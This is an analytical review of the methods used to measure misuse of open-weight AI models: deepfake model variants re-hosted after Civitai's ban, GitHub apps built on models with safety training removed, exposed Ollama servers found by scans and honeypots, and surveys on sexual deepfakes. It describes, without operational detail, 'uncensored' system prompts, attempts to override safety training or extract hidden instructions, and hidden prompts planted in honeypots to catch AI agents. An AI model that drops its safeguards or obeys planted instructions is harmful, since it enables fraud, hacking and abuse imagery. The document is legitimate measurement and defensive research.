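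Many of the files survived because Civitai users organised on the chat service Discord before the deadline to save variants and upload them to Hugging Face, often under names such as "LORA" or "Test model". A separate website let people look up a deleted variant and find its new location. 404 Media found more than 5,000 deleted variants by searching that website with a spreadsheet that Wagner and Cetinic had kept. The spreadsheet included each file's hash, a string calculated from the file's contents that stays the same when someone renames it.

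A search by name would have missed these copies. Hawkins and colleagues found 197 deepfake variants on Hugging Face in their 2024 sample. If they had repeated the study in the summer of 2025, they would have seen the listings disappear from Civitai but might have noticed little change on Hugging Face, even though thousands of files had moved there. The new pages lack the original tags, descriptions and download counts, so they are also much weaker evidence of the files' purpose and popularity.

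Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, ran into this problem on a larger scale. They searched eight sites for image models advertised for purposes that at least one site prohibits or restricts, and by May 2026 had found 23,947. Only 935 of these were for depicting real people, compared with more than 34,000 on Civitai alone at the end of 2024. The ban must explain part of the difference, but so does the search method. They searched for 99 keywords, and a variant called "Test model", or one with only an actress's name, could easily match none of them. They report that their classifier caught 94% of the harmful models in a hand-checked sample, but the keyword search had already found every model in that sample. They describe their total as a lower bound.

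Copying also distorts Wang and colleagues' count. About a third of their 23,947 listings are on an archive site that collects models from other hubs, and they count each copy separately. Of the archive's listings from April 2025, 79% date from 24 April, the day after Civitai announced its first restrictions that year. They interpret this spike as a migration in response to the new rules. But the archive consists entirely of models from elsewhere, so its operators or a few volunteers could have produced the spike by copying thousands of listings in a day. The number of new harmful models on Civitai itself barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

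At least 997 of the archive's listings were for models that Civitai had already removed. The files for many of the listings are on Hugging Face, where 62% of the repositories holding them have no description and another 18% have an empty one.

None of these studies measured how many abusive images people made before and after the ban, so its effect on misuse is unknown. The ban may well have reduced casual use, since finding a variant now takes more effort. People on the 4chan board could still get variants when Cui and colleagues began observing them eight months later. Nearly all the sexual variants the researchers found there were available through a single archive, and 63% of that archive's variants had been deleted from their original site at least once.

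## Language models with safety training removed, and the software built on them

Developers train most open-weight language models to refuse requests for things like malware or scam messages. Other people publish variants without this training, usually labeled "uncensored", and programmers build applications on them. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a census by the AI security company 10a Labs, covers both the models and the applications, and classes 25% of the applications as "explicitly malicious". That figure is a share of applications and does not measure what share of users misuse open models.

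### How 10a Labs counted

10a Labs searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords, reviewed everything 15 prolific accounts had published, and found 17,727 candidate repositories. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted them and rejected 30% as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360 consisted of 3,471 original modified models, 8,164 repackaged copies compressed to run on ordinary computers, 547 blends of several models, and 178 sets of harmful training data.

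To find applications, the company searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, for the names of modified models, words describing applications, and topic labels. It narrowed 44,705 candidates to 1,643 applications that run on a modified model or at least recommend one. It sorted these into two categories, with none for harmless applications. It classed 411 as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous, because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

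### What the 25% is a share of

The 25% figure is a share of 1,643 published applications that 10a Labs selected for their connection to a modified model. The sample excludes applications built on ordinary open models, so the figure is not the malicious share of open-model software in general.

The figure also doesn't measure the share of users who use malicious applications. If each malicious application had 20 users and each ambiguous one had 500, that share would be about 1%. If those numbers were swapped, it would be 89%. 10a Labs has no data on users, but many of the applications probably have very few. Together they have about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, and 109 applications account for 4,264 of them. The others average about five each. By contrast, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a single erotic role-play website, built on modified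 models, with more than 14,000 active users.

Studying only users of modified models also leaves out people who misuse other models. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified language models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80% of the prompts on average, but the unmodified ones still complied with 19%, without elaborate attempts to trick them. Criminals also use hosted services. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, and found that people there had mostly adopted mainstream AI products. They also found that commentators had overstated the role of models without safeguards in teaching people to hack. Their study covers the online cybercrime underground, so organised crime groups and governments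 may behave differently.

### Search terms and definitions

Lin and colleagues had already done a smaller version of the same count by hand. They searched GitHub only for the names of modified models and found 1,045 repositories. Two security professionals spent seven days reading them, identified 229 applications, and classed 14 of those as malicious. Lin and colleagues also looked for websites built on modified models, using seven directories of AI tools, two of which list only sexual chatbots.

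| Applications counted | How the researchers found them | Classed as malicious |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, Lin and colleagues | Names of modified models | 14 of 229 (6%) |
| GitHub, 10a Labs | Names of modified models, application terms, topic labels | 411 of 1,643 (25%) |
| Websites, Lin and colleagues | Directories of AI tools | 43 of 52 (83%) |

The search terms probably explain part of the gap between the two GitHub figures. All 14 of the malicious applications that Lin and colleagues found there were for NSFW role-play or storytelling, including a chatbot that imitates Hitler, whereas 10a Labs found 257 cybersecurity tools. A search for model names finds whatever people have built with those models. Adding terms related to hacking would find more hacking tools and raise the malicious share, even if programmers were building the same things. The 10a Labs data also run about eight months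 later, so some of the difference may be real growth.

The definition of misuse matters at least as much. Lin and colleagues count NSFW role-play, which is often erotic, as a malicious service. Of the 43 websites they classify as malicious, 37 offer it and only ten offer help with hacking or malicious code. Some role-play sites have hosted scenarios involving child sexual abuse, but sexual fiction about invented adults is lawful in many countries.

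The count of 411 malicious applications has a similar problem. Besides the 257 cybersecurity tools, 10a Labs found nine malware generators. Even if all 266 were malicious, the other 145 would have to come from other categories. At most 92 of them could be applications for NSFW role-play and storytelling, so at least 53 must be chatbots, document tools or something else. Anyone who defines misuse as preparing or committing a harmful act would need to know what those 145 do.

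The search misses applications, such as fraud tools, that are kept in private repositories or published without mentioning the model. GitHub also returns at most 1,000 results per query, so 10a Labs thinks the true number of non-English applications is probably larger.

### What the classifier's errors could do

10a Labs used a single pass by a language model, had no human check the results, and did not measure the model's error rate. Errors could have entered at two points, and the misclassification formula for prevalence gives the possible size of their effects.

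10a Labs kept 3.7% of the candidates when it narrowed them to applications. If the classifier wrongly accepted 1% of the irrelevant candidates, about 430 of the 1,643 applications would not belong in the count.

The label "explicitly malicious" is less rare, so errors in either direction could matter. *AraCrypto-ML* (Bessghaier, Rouine and colleagues, 2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, gives a sense of how large such errors could be. A language model labelled 23.9% of 10,000 posts as promotional. Checked against human labels on 1,000 of the posts, it had caught 89% of the promotional posts but had also flagged 12% of the others. Correcting for these errors lowered the share to 15.0%.

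With the same error rates, 10a Labs' 25% would fall to about 16%. A more cautious classifier, which caught 70% of malicious applications and wrongly flagged only 2% of the rest, would imply a true share of 34%, and nobody knows which estimate is closer.

The model in the cryptocurrency study made systematic mistakes, tending to treat hype as promotion. For example, it labeled a post saying that Bitcoin could make the reader a millionaire as promotion, while human reviewers classed it as market commentary. A classifier could similarly mistake a novelty chatbot with a menacing name for a criminal tool, or miss a real scam tool whose maker describes it as marketing software.

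GPT-5 may well be better than this. Sokhansanj compared five language models' judgements with 300 of his own labels on whether a response complied with an unsafe request. GPT-5 agreed with him 99.7% of the time and the worst model 68.3%. However, recognising a refusal is easier than inferring what an application is for from its description and code. Lin and colleagues had an older language model judge from descriptions whether models were uncensored. It was right 85% of the time, compared with 74% for keyword matching.

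### What a hand-checked sample would add

Suppose that reviewers read 100 of the malicious applications and 300 of the ambiguous ones, chosen at random. If they agreed that 60 of the first group were malicious and found 15 malicious ones in the second, the estimated share would be

25% × 0.60 + 75% × 0.05 ≈ 19%

with a margin of error of about three percentage points. At the pace of Lin and colleagues' reviewers, this would take about three days. The sample has to be random because error rates measured on a convenient set of examples may not hold for the data as a whole, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*.

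Reviewers would also need to sample the roughly 43,000 rejected GitHub candidates. If they read 300 and found no relevant applications, the rejected set could still contain up to about 430, by the rule of three.

A small sample can't make up for a very poor classifier. When sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the standard correction becomes unstable and the margin of error can grow sharply (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026).

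Human reviewers might also disagree about what is malicious. Bessghaier and colleagues' two annotators labeled 399 of the 1,000 posts differently before a third person settled the disputes. The corrected share of educational posts was 12.7% using the first annotator's labels and 24.0% using the second's. Two reviewers who disagreed about whether a password-cracking tool is malicious could produce an equally wide gap.

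### The ambiguous 75%

10a Labs stresses that the makers of the ambiguous applications removed safety constraints deliberately. This point has some merit, because ordinary models are easy to get, and someone who seeks out one that never refuses presumably expects to ask for things that other models would refuse.

But many programmers may have chosen modified models for convenience. One family of these models powers 30% of the applications, and 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the family being available by default in a popular registry, where programmers can install it with one command. Some applications merely recommend a modified model. About 16% of all the applications process documents, and a programmer summarising crime reports or medical records may simply want to avoid refusals.

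People also want unrestricted answers for lawful reasons. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied discussions on a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. Members used uncensored models for horror writing and erotic role-play, and complained about "paternalistic" filters. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), the head of an AI security company cites cybersecurity research and catching criminals as uses, and a terrorism researcher suggests that police could simulate attacks. The survey *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) found that people who got around chatbots' refusals did so about equally often for entertainment, to explore the chatbot's limits, and to get specific information. The survey didn't cover modified models, but it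 shows that getting around a refusal is weak evidence of a harmful purpose.

These sources can't establish that most use is lawful. Forum members have little reason to post about their crimes. Michigan Public calls the evidence of how people use these models anecdotal, and it also reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives. An estimate therefore shouldn't count the ambiguous applications as either misuse or harmless use.

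### Why the number of models is a poor proxy for use

Modified models are much easier to count than their users, but the 10a Labs data suggest that the number of models can change separately from how much they are used. New GitHub applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. This growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, as the registry with one-command installation matured. The surge in models came later, with producers publishing about 89 original modified models a month until November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards.

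10a Labs concludes that the growth in applications followed ease of installation more closely than it followed the number of models. As evidence, 43% of the applications' instruction files mention the registry, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Members of the Reddit forum also complained about complicated installation, which one called a "usability nightmare".

The timing is only suggestive, because GitHub projects of all kinds may have multiplied in 2025 as AI tools made code easier to write, and 10a Labs has no comparison group. Its data also end in early March 2026, perhaps too soon for programmers to have built much on the newest models. Still, a researcher who used the number of models as a proxy for use would have reported that use nearly quadrupled that winter, without evidence that anyone had started using them.

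Repackaged copies make the number of models an even less reliable proxy for use. In Sokhansanj's data, which cover 8,608 repositories up to September 2025, compressed versions made up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of the downloads. Repositories from 20 accounts received 86% of all downloads. If Hugging Face deleted thousands of little-used copies, the number of models would fall steeply but use would barely change.

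Downloads are a better proxy, but the total depends on which models count as uncensored. The repositories Sokhansanj studied had 43.1 million downloads, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for one ordinary Alibaba model. Lin and colleagues' average of 15,461 downloads across 11,598 models implies a total of about 179 million, even though they collected their data two months earlier. They included ordinary models that developers had released without adequate safeguards, one of which had almost 20 million downloads. Internet scans come closer to measuring use because they can find computers running a model, including some with prompts that remove safeguards.

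## Exposed Ollama servers: internet scans and decoys

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight language models on the user's own computer. By default it accepts requests only from that computer, but changing one setting makes it accept requests from anywhere on the internet. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that Ollama does not require a login, so anyone who finds such a server can list its models, use them and add new ones.

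According to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), most people who run Ollama are developers, researchers or hobbyists who change its network settings to reach the model from another machine. An exposed server is therefore usually a mistake, not a sign of bad intent. Researchers can find these servers by scanning the internet and examine the self-hosted models on them without the owners' cooperation. They also set up decoys, or honeypots, which imitate exposed servers.

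### The SentinelLABS and Censys scan

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that maps the internet, looked for exposed Ollama servers over 293 days in 2025. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts (internet addresses where an Ollama server answered) in 130 countries.

Most of these hosts were reachable only briefly. The middle row and the averages in this table follow from the published figures:

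| How often the scan found the host | Share of hosts | Share of observations | Average observations per host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 36% | under 1% | 1 |
| 2 to 100 times | about 51% | about 23% | about 19 |
| More than 100 times | 13% | nearly 76% | about 240 |

The scan averaged about 24,700 observations a day. If it recorded each reachable host about once a day, only about a seventh of the 175,108 hosts were exposed at any one time. There were probably also fewer computers than hosts, because home internet connections often change address, so one computer can appear as several hosts. SentinelLABS classed 56% of the hosts as being on telecom networks, which include home internet providers.

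Counting observations instead of hosts can greatly change a misuse rate. Suppose 201 hosts show some sign of misuse. If the scan found each of them only once, they account for 0.003% of observations, but if they all belong to the persistent 13% of hosts, they account for about 0.7%. Persistent hosts are also more useful to someone looking for a free model to abuse than a server that disappears after an hour. SentinelLABS identified about 5,000 capable hosts that were reachable 87% of the time on average.

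Observations still measure how long a server was reachable, not how much anyone used it. In April 2026, insecurestack checked 254 exposed servers in the European Union and found that between 8% and 12% were running a model at any given moment, while the others were idle (*EU's exposed AI infrastructure*).

### Why the counts of exposed servers disagree

The scan by insecurestack also shows how hard it is to measure growth. A query on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, returned over 25,000 exposed Ollama servers in April 2026. The security group Cisco Talos had found 1,139 with the same query in September 2025. insecurestack acknowledges that Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama, but argues that this cannot explain a 22-fold increase.

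Differences between the scans probably explain most of the increase. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports a one-day count of 21,100 from that same September, so Shodan must have missed the great majority of exposed servers at the time. The April figure is about 20% higher than the Censys count, and even that comparison mixes two companies' methods.

About half of the 21,100 hosts may have been decoys. Censys found that over half were on one of Amazon's networks, and most of those appeared to be running 49 or more services at once. Few people run that many services on one machine, but a decoy might do so to attract every kind of attacker. After Censys removed hosts with more than 45 services, 10,600 remained. SentinelLABS does not report a similar correction, so its 175,108 hosts may include many decoys.

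Later counts differ even more. In May, ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) repeated the security company Cyera's figure of over 300,000. Cornelißen reports that a scan by another company, Rapid7, found 7,675 open Ollama servers in November. It is hard to believe that 97% of exposed servers disappeared in six months, and scans differ in what they count. Some add up every address found over a long period, while others count one day. Some check only Ollama's usual port (the numbered channel on which a program listens), but Censys found more than a quarter of the servers on other ports.

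This uncertainty also affects any rate of misuse per exposed server. If investigators knew of 200 abusive servers, the rate would be under 0.1% using Cyera's count of exposed servers and 2.6% using Rapid7's.

### Two figures for harmful system prompts

The SentinelLABS scan produced two figures that people could mistake for estimates of misuse. Both concern system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave in every conversation. SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts, or 0.11% of all hosts, with standard "uncensored" prompts, which tell a model to drop its safety restrictions. SentinelLABS calls the count a lower bound because it could read only the prompts that servers revealed.

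A January 2026 Reuters story about the same research, Vicens's *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, gave a much higher figure. It reported that the researchers could see system prompts for roughly a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity, including hacking, harassment, fraud and, in some cases, CSAM.

The Reuters figure is about 65 times higher because it uses a different numerator and denominator. If we treat hosts and models as interchangeable, the quarter of hosts with visible prompts is about 43,800, and 7.5% of those is about 3,300. That makes the broad category of prompts that "could enable harm" about 16 times as large as the narrow category of standard uncensored prompts. The Reuters denominator also includes only hosts with visible prompts instead of all hosts, which raises the rate by another factor of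 four.

Nobody saw the other three-quarters of the prompts, so the share for all the models could be anywhere from 1.9%, if none of the hidden prompts could enable harm, to 77%, if all of them could. The true share is probably near the bottom of that range, since a model may show no system prompt because nobody wrote one.

Neither account explains how the researchers decided which prompts could enable harm, or how often they misclassified one. If they mistakenly flagged 3% of harmless prompts and missed no harmful ones, the standard correction would lower the 7.5% figure to 4.6%.

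A prompt also shows only how someone set up a model. Someone who instructs a model never to refuse may want to write horror stories, as the discussions on Reddit showed, or may never use the model at all. Later coverage missed this distinction. OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's database of AI incidents, says that hackers are exploiting thousands of these models for scams, disinformation and child abuse material. SentinelLABS described what attackers could do with the servers but did not count crimes. One of its executives told Vicens that some of the use was "obviously criminal", but gave no number.

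### Strangers on other people's servers

A server's owner may not have written its system prompts. According to Cornelißen, Rapid7 examined the lists of models on the 7,675 servers it found and saw signs that strangers had accessed 4,209 of them (54.8%). On 1,817 servers, somebody had loaded a model from a bare internet address instead of a named source. Others contained entries that looked like markers left by automated tools.

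A stranger who can add a model to an exposed server can also give it a system prompt. SentinelLABS took the repeated wording of the 201 uncensored prompts as evidence of "a repeatable pattern rather than isolated experimentation". The repetition could come from many owners copying a popular template or from one person adding the same prompt to other people's servers.

Researchers would have to read users' prompts to learn what people do with exposed models. UpGuard, a security company, could do this in 2025 because some servers running llama.cpp, another program for running language models, revealed their users' prompts. *Security Flaw in AI Chatbots Exposes Explicit User Fantasies* (Kost, 2025) reports that UpGuard found about 400 exposed systems, 117 of them leaking prompts, and collected data for 24 hours. Systems at two addresses were generating sexual role-play involving child characters.

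Two out of 117 is 1.7%, and even if the 117 were a random sample of similar servers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2% to 6%. One day of observation could also miss occasional misusers. But UpGuard observed people's requests, which are better evidence of use than any number of system prompts. Those requests may have come from customers of a chatbot service rather than from the people running the servers.

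All of these figures leave out people who kept Ollama's default setting. They are almost certainly the large majority of its users, and they may misuse models more or less often than people with exposed servers do. Someone knowingly committing a crime has a good reason to keep his server private. But a company that runs a model for its own staff is more likely than a hobbyist to have a firewall, and most of what it does is presumably legal. Nobody has the data on private users needed to correct for either difference.

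### What decoys have recorded

Unlike a scan, which finds servers, a decoy detects the people looking for them. No one has an ordinary reason to contact a decoy, so its operator can record every request without first filtering out legitimate traffic.

*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes four decoy Ollama servers, two in a commercial data centre and two on a university network. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys belonging to Vectoral, a fraud and abuse detection company. GreyNoise, which monitors internet-wide scanning, also ran Ollama decoys. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) instead describes decoys that imitated ordinary vulnerable servers. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran them to find out whether AI agents were among the hackers attacking such servers.

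| Study | What the decoys imitated | Duration | Contacts recorded | Possible misuse identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworr and Volkov | Ordinary servers with remote login | About three months | 8,130,731 attempts | 8 potential AI agents |
| GreyNoise | Ollama servers | October 2025 to January 2026 | 91,403 sessions | Two scanning campaigns |
| Elzer and colleagues | Ollama servers | 84 days, June to September 2026 | 290,887 requests | 19 toxic prompts, plus attacks on the server software |
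| Lenhard | Ollama and two similar programs | Four weeks from late October 2026 | 426,832 requests | Attempts by about 33 addresses to override safety training, plus attacks on the server software |

The large numbers in the fourth column are nearly useless for estimating how many people were involved. Two internet addresses produced 80,469 of GreyNoise's 91,403 sessions, or 88%, in eleven days. In the data from Elzer and colleagues, one address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, more than a fifth of the total for all four decoys, while a typical address sent two or three.

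Most visitors never asked for anything harmful. In the study by Elzer and colleagues, 79% of requests were for information about the server or its models, and 19% were for a model to produce something. Most of these prompts were tests. More than half were arithmetic problems, and many others were instructions to repeat a word or spell it backwards. Nineteen prompts, about one in 2,900, were toxic, such as a request for instructions to make an illegal drug.

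In Lenhard's data, attempts to override a model's safety training or extract its hidden instructions made up 1.8% of requests and came from 0.3% of addresses. Only about 6% of addresses ever sent a request for a model to generate anything, and such attempts came from about 5% of those. The last rate is the closest of the three to a share of users, but it is based on only about 660 addresses, most of which were probably just used to test whether the model worked.

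### Decoys without a working model

The 19 toxic prompts do not show that few people want free models for harmful purposes, because the decoys that Elzer and colleagues built had no model behind them. The simpler pair gave every prompt the same kind of fixed reply, and the more elaborate pair could also do basic arithmetic and repeat words. Someone who wanted to write thousands of scam emails would probably test the server, get a strange answer and leave.

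The visitors' tests seem designed to expose such decoys. Lenhard describes a riddle about a farmer's sheep in which the numbers changed every time, so that a prepared answer would be wrong. A decoy that fails the test records only the test, not what the visitor would have done next.

An earlier experiment with working models had a very different result. In 2024 the security company Permiso deliberately leaked an access key that let anyone who found it use AI models hosted by Amazon. Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* reports that the company logged every prompt and answer, and that an intruder was using the account to run a sexual role-play service. According to Krebs on Security (2024), the account processed over 75,000 requests in two days, almost all of them sexual and some involving child sexual abuse.

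Permiso's decoy concerned a hosted service, so its counts don't measure how often people misuse downloaded models. But it does show that a decoy's design and duration strongly affect its results. Intruders tried the key within minutes, but SC Media reports that heavy use began only about 40 days later. If Permiso had stopped after a month, it might have concluded that the thieves were only curious. The 75,000 requests also came through a single operator, whose number of customers is unknown.

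### Looking for AI agents among the attackers

Reworr and Volkov had to recognise a few AI agents among millions of simple automated programs. In the text their decoys displayed, they hid instructions for any language model reading it to take an unusual extra step. An ordinary attack program would ignore the instructions. A person might follow them but would need several seconds to read and type, whereas the agents Reworr and Volkov had tested typically answered within 1.7 seconds.

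The decoys used ten internet addresses in various countries, and some had names suggesting government defence systems. Out of 8,130,731 attempts, eight sessions responded to the hidden instructions, or about one in a million. At least one of the eight often took more than ten seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov thought it probably came from a human who had played along.

The count could also be too low, because an agent that ignored the hidden instruction would look like any other program. The decoys imitated only one kind of public server, and Reworr and Volkov point out that attackers who pursue well-protected targets would not appear in the data. The test also cannot distinguish agents running on open-weight models from those running on hosted ones. The one-in-a-million rate therefore measures only detected agents per attempted login. The data is mostly from 2024, and AI agents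 have become far more capable since then.

More recent decoys have caught people using exposed models for hacking. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs recorded three operators who used its decoy servers to power offensive tools. Two ran programs that automatically search for weaknesses in computer systems, and the third ran a coding agent with instructions meant to suppress refusals. Elzer and colleagues, whose decoys went online a month later, found no one using them to attack others. Since their decoys could not generate useful answers, this is only weak evidence that the practice had become less common.

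### Who contacts a decoy

People who contact a decoy are looking for someone else's model, which someone running a downloaded model at home has no need to do. Decoys therefore miss most direct users of open-weight models, whether or not they misuse them. There is also no count of ordinary users, so the number of misusers found can't be turned into a rate. If a decoy records no misuse, the rule of three can't be used to put an upper bound on the rate, because the decoy's visitors are not a random sample of the model's users.

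Many visitors may not have wanted an open-weight model. GreyNoise concluded that the two busiest addresses in its data were being used to look for misconfigured servers that gave free access to commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude. The questions sent most often from them included how many states there are in the United States. GreyNoise classed the activity as a professional operation preparing for later attacks, because the same addresses had a long history of probing for software flaws.

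Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, found the same question in the decoy logs of the SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer-supported monitoring project. He thought the senders were looking for open models "not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them". The question fits both his explanation and GreyNoise's. The addresses' history supports GreyNoise's explanation in the case it studied, but is not evidence about other people who send the same question.

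Researchers' own traffic also contaminates the data. GreyNoise thought a second campaign, from 62 addresses in 27 countries, was "probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters" (companies pay the latter for finding flaws). Elzer and colleagues note that research scanners contact their decoys. For its September 2025 study, Censys sent two prompts to each of the 10,600 servers on its list, asking about the model's purpose and its instructions, and about 1,500 replied. A decoy operator who received those prompts could easily have classified them as an attempt to steal the model's system prompt.

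The exposed servers that scans find include decoys, and the visitors that decoys record include scanners. If ten companies each started scanning every day, decoys would record far more contacts even if misuse stayed the same.

Decoys may also miss the most capable attackers. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites earlier work in which an AI hacking tool correctly identified open-source decoys in 97% of cases when its instructions included clues for recognising them, compared with 19% without the clues. The clues are easy to add. As more attackers add them, decoys will increasingly record only careless people, and a fall in recorded attacks could mean that attackers have got better at avoiding decoys.

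### What scans and decoys are good for

A single decoy can prove that a behaviour exists. Before Zenity Labs published its three cases, it was reasonable to doubt that anyone used strangers' model servers to run hacking tools. The cases show that some people do, but they can't be used to estimate what percentage.

Decoys also reveal methods that server owners can defend against. Elzer and colleagues recorded 501 requests to download models altered to remove refusals, and Lenhard found visitors to Vectoral's decoys trying to save a persona that never refuses. These attempts support the suspicion that strangers wrote some of the uncensored prompts SentinelLABS found on real servers.

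Trends are harder to measure, but they can be tracked if the method stays the same. Elzer and colleagues recorded about 870 requests per decoy per day, and Lenhard recorded about 1,090 a few weeks later. The difference could reflect growth, but the decoys imitated different programs and the figures depend heavily on a few busy addresses. *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026), from the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation, describes a better basis for tracking change. The foundation has begun daily scans for exposed copies of 15 programs that let AI agents carry out attacks, and it also operates decoys. If it keeps the list and the scanning method fixed, a sustained rise in the number of distinct hosts would be meaningful evidence of growth, although the scans would still miss properly secured copies.

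### Legal and ethical limits

Researchers can learn more by interfering more with other people's computers. Asking a server for its list of models is a small intrusion, while sending it prompts, as Censys did, uses the owner's electricity and computing power without permission. Changing anything on the server would be worse, and insecurestack used only its own machine to confirm that strangers can delete models from an exposed server. Privacy is also a problem, because UpGuard's data included sexual fantasies that people had typed believing nobody else would read them.

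Elzer and colleagues obtained their university's permission, made sure their decoys never contacted other computers unprompted, and disguised visitors' addresses before publishing the data. The decoys ran no real model, so nobody could use them to cause harm. Permiso's approach produced far more informative data, but for two days its account provided a working service to people writing sexual role-play, some of it about children. Researchers planning a similar study would need to decide in advance what to block and when to shut it down.

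Some decoys are built to compromise the attacker's computer. *Say Shibboleth* describes one that leads an attacking AI agent to compromise its operator's machine, and another that uses booby-trapped files to take control of the attacker's machine. Breaking into a computer is a crime in most countries, even if an attack came from it. The computer may also belong to an innocent person, because attackers can route their traffic through exposed servers in private homes, as SentinelLABS warns.

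The law makes a working decoy hardest to run for the misuse that most concerns regulators, the generation of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). All the decoys described here handled only text. A decoy that generated images could produce and store CSAM, which is illegal to possess in most countries, with at most narrow exceptions for research.

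## Surveys that ask people whether they have made sexual deepfakes

Asking people whether they have made sexual deepfakes does not require researchers to produce illegal images or access anyone else's computer. A survey can also estimate what share of a population, such as the adults of one country, has made them, which counts of downloads, listings and servers cannot do. But the result depends on who takes part, how the questions are worded and whether people answer truthfully. Published figures range from under 2% to over 55%.

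The lowest estimate comes from *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024), a 2023 survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries, in which 1.8% reported making, sharing or threatening to share a deepfake pornographic video. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a later survey of 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2026). In that survey, 3.2% reported making, sharing or threatening to share AI-generated sexual images of someone without consent.

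Surveys of young people differ much more. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (Thorn, a child-protection non-profit, 2025) found that 2% of Americans aged 13 to 20 had made deepfake nudes of someone else. *Teens in the AI Era* (Common Sense Media, 2026) found that 8% of American teenagers had made AI-generated sexual content. *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents in the United States* (Steel, 2026) reported that 55.3% of American adolescents had made an image with a "nudification" tool, which shows what a person might look like without clothes. *Prevalence of AI-Supported Sexual Activities Among Adults in Germany* (Döring, Mikhailova and Mohseni, 2026) found that 11.3% of German adults had made AI-generated pornography in the past year.

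| Survey | People surveyed | What counted | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues, 2024 | 16,693 adults in ten countries | Making, sharing or threatening to share a deepfake sexual video of someone | Since age 18 | 1.8% |
| Thorn | 1,200 Americans aged 13–20 | Making deepfake nudes of someone else | Ever | 2% |
| Umbach and colleagues, 2026 | 7,231 adults in three countries | Making, sharing or threatening to share AI-generated sexual photos or videos of someone | Since age 18 | 3.2% |
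| Common Sense Media | 1,314 Americans aged 13–17 | Making any AI-generated sexual content | Ever | 8% |
| Döring and colleagues | 2,658 Germans aged 18–75 | Making any AI-generated pornography | Past 12 months | 11.3% |
| Steel | 557 Americans aged 13–17 | Making a nude image with a nudification tool | Ever | 55.3% |

### What the questions covered

The three lowest figures concern images of other people, while the three highest include images that show only the respondent or no real person. For example, the German and Common Sense Media surveys count someone who generates a nude of an invented adult, even though that image is not NCII.

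The 1.8% figure uses an unusually narrow definition that covers only deepfake videos. Umbach and colleagues first asked about image-based sexual abuse in general. They then asked people who reported digitally altered images whether any of these were videos and, if so, whether the video was a deepfake. Someone who had used an app to undress a photograph of a colleague would not count.

The figure also includes people who may never have used an AI model. Creating a deepfake was reported by 1.0% of respondents, threatening to share one by 1.0%, and sharing one by 0.7%. Some people reported more than one of these acts, but at least 0.8% reported sharing or threatening to share a deepfake and did not report creating one. The 1.0% who reported creating one is the more relevant figure for estimating how many people misuse a model.

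A second question in the same survey gave a lower result. The researchers asked the about 28% of respondents who were familiar with deepfake pornography what they had done with it. Of all respondents, 0.6% said they had made it of ordinary people. The difference from the 1.0% from the first question could be due to deepfakes of celebrities, the different wording, or people who never saw the second question.

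The two surveys are weak evidence of a trend in either direction because they covered different countries and used different panel companies. The overall rate rose from 1.8% to 3.2%, but the highest rate in the later survey, 6.1%, was in the United Kingdom, which the earlier one left out. The American rate was 2.6% both times, even though the later survey also counted photographs. In Australia the rate rose from 2.4% to 3.5%.

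Common Sense Media defined sexual content broadly enough to include AI-generated pictures of people in revealing clothes. Among the 231 teenagers who had made such content or knew someone who had, about half said it depicted fictional characters, and 63% said it depicted themselves or people they knew. They could choose several answers, and the question covered their friends' creations as well as their own, so the share of all teenagers who made sexual images of another real person could be well below 8%.

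Another question in that survey shows how much wording matters. Among the 586 teenagers who had seen AI-generated sexual content, only 3% chose "I made it myself" when asked how they had encountered it. That is about 18 people, or 1.3% of the whole sample. Roughly six times as many, about 105, said elsewhere in the survey that they had made some. Perhaps many didn't think of making an image as a way of encountering it.

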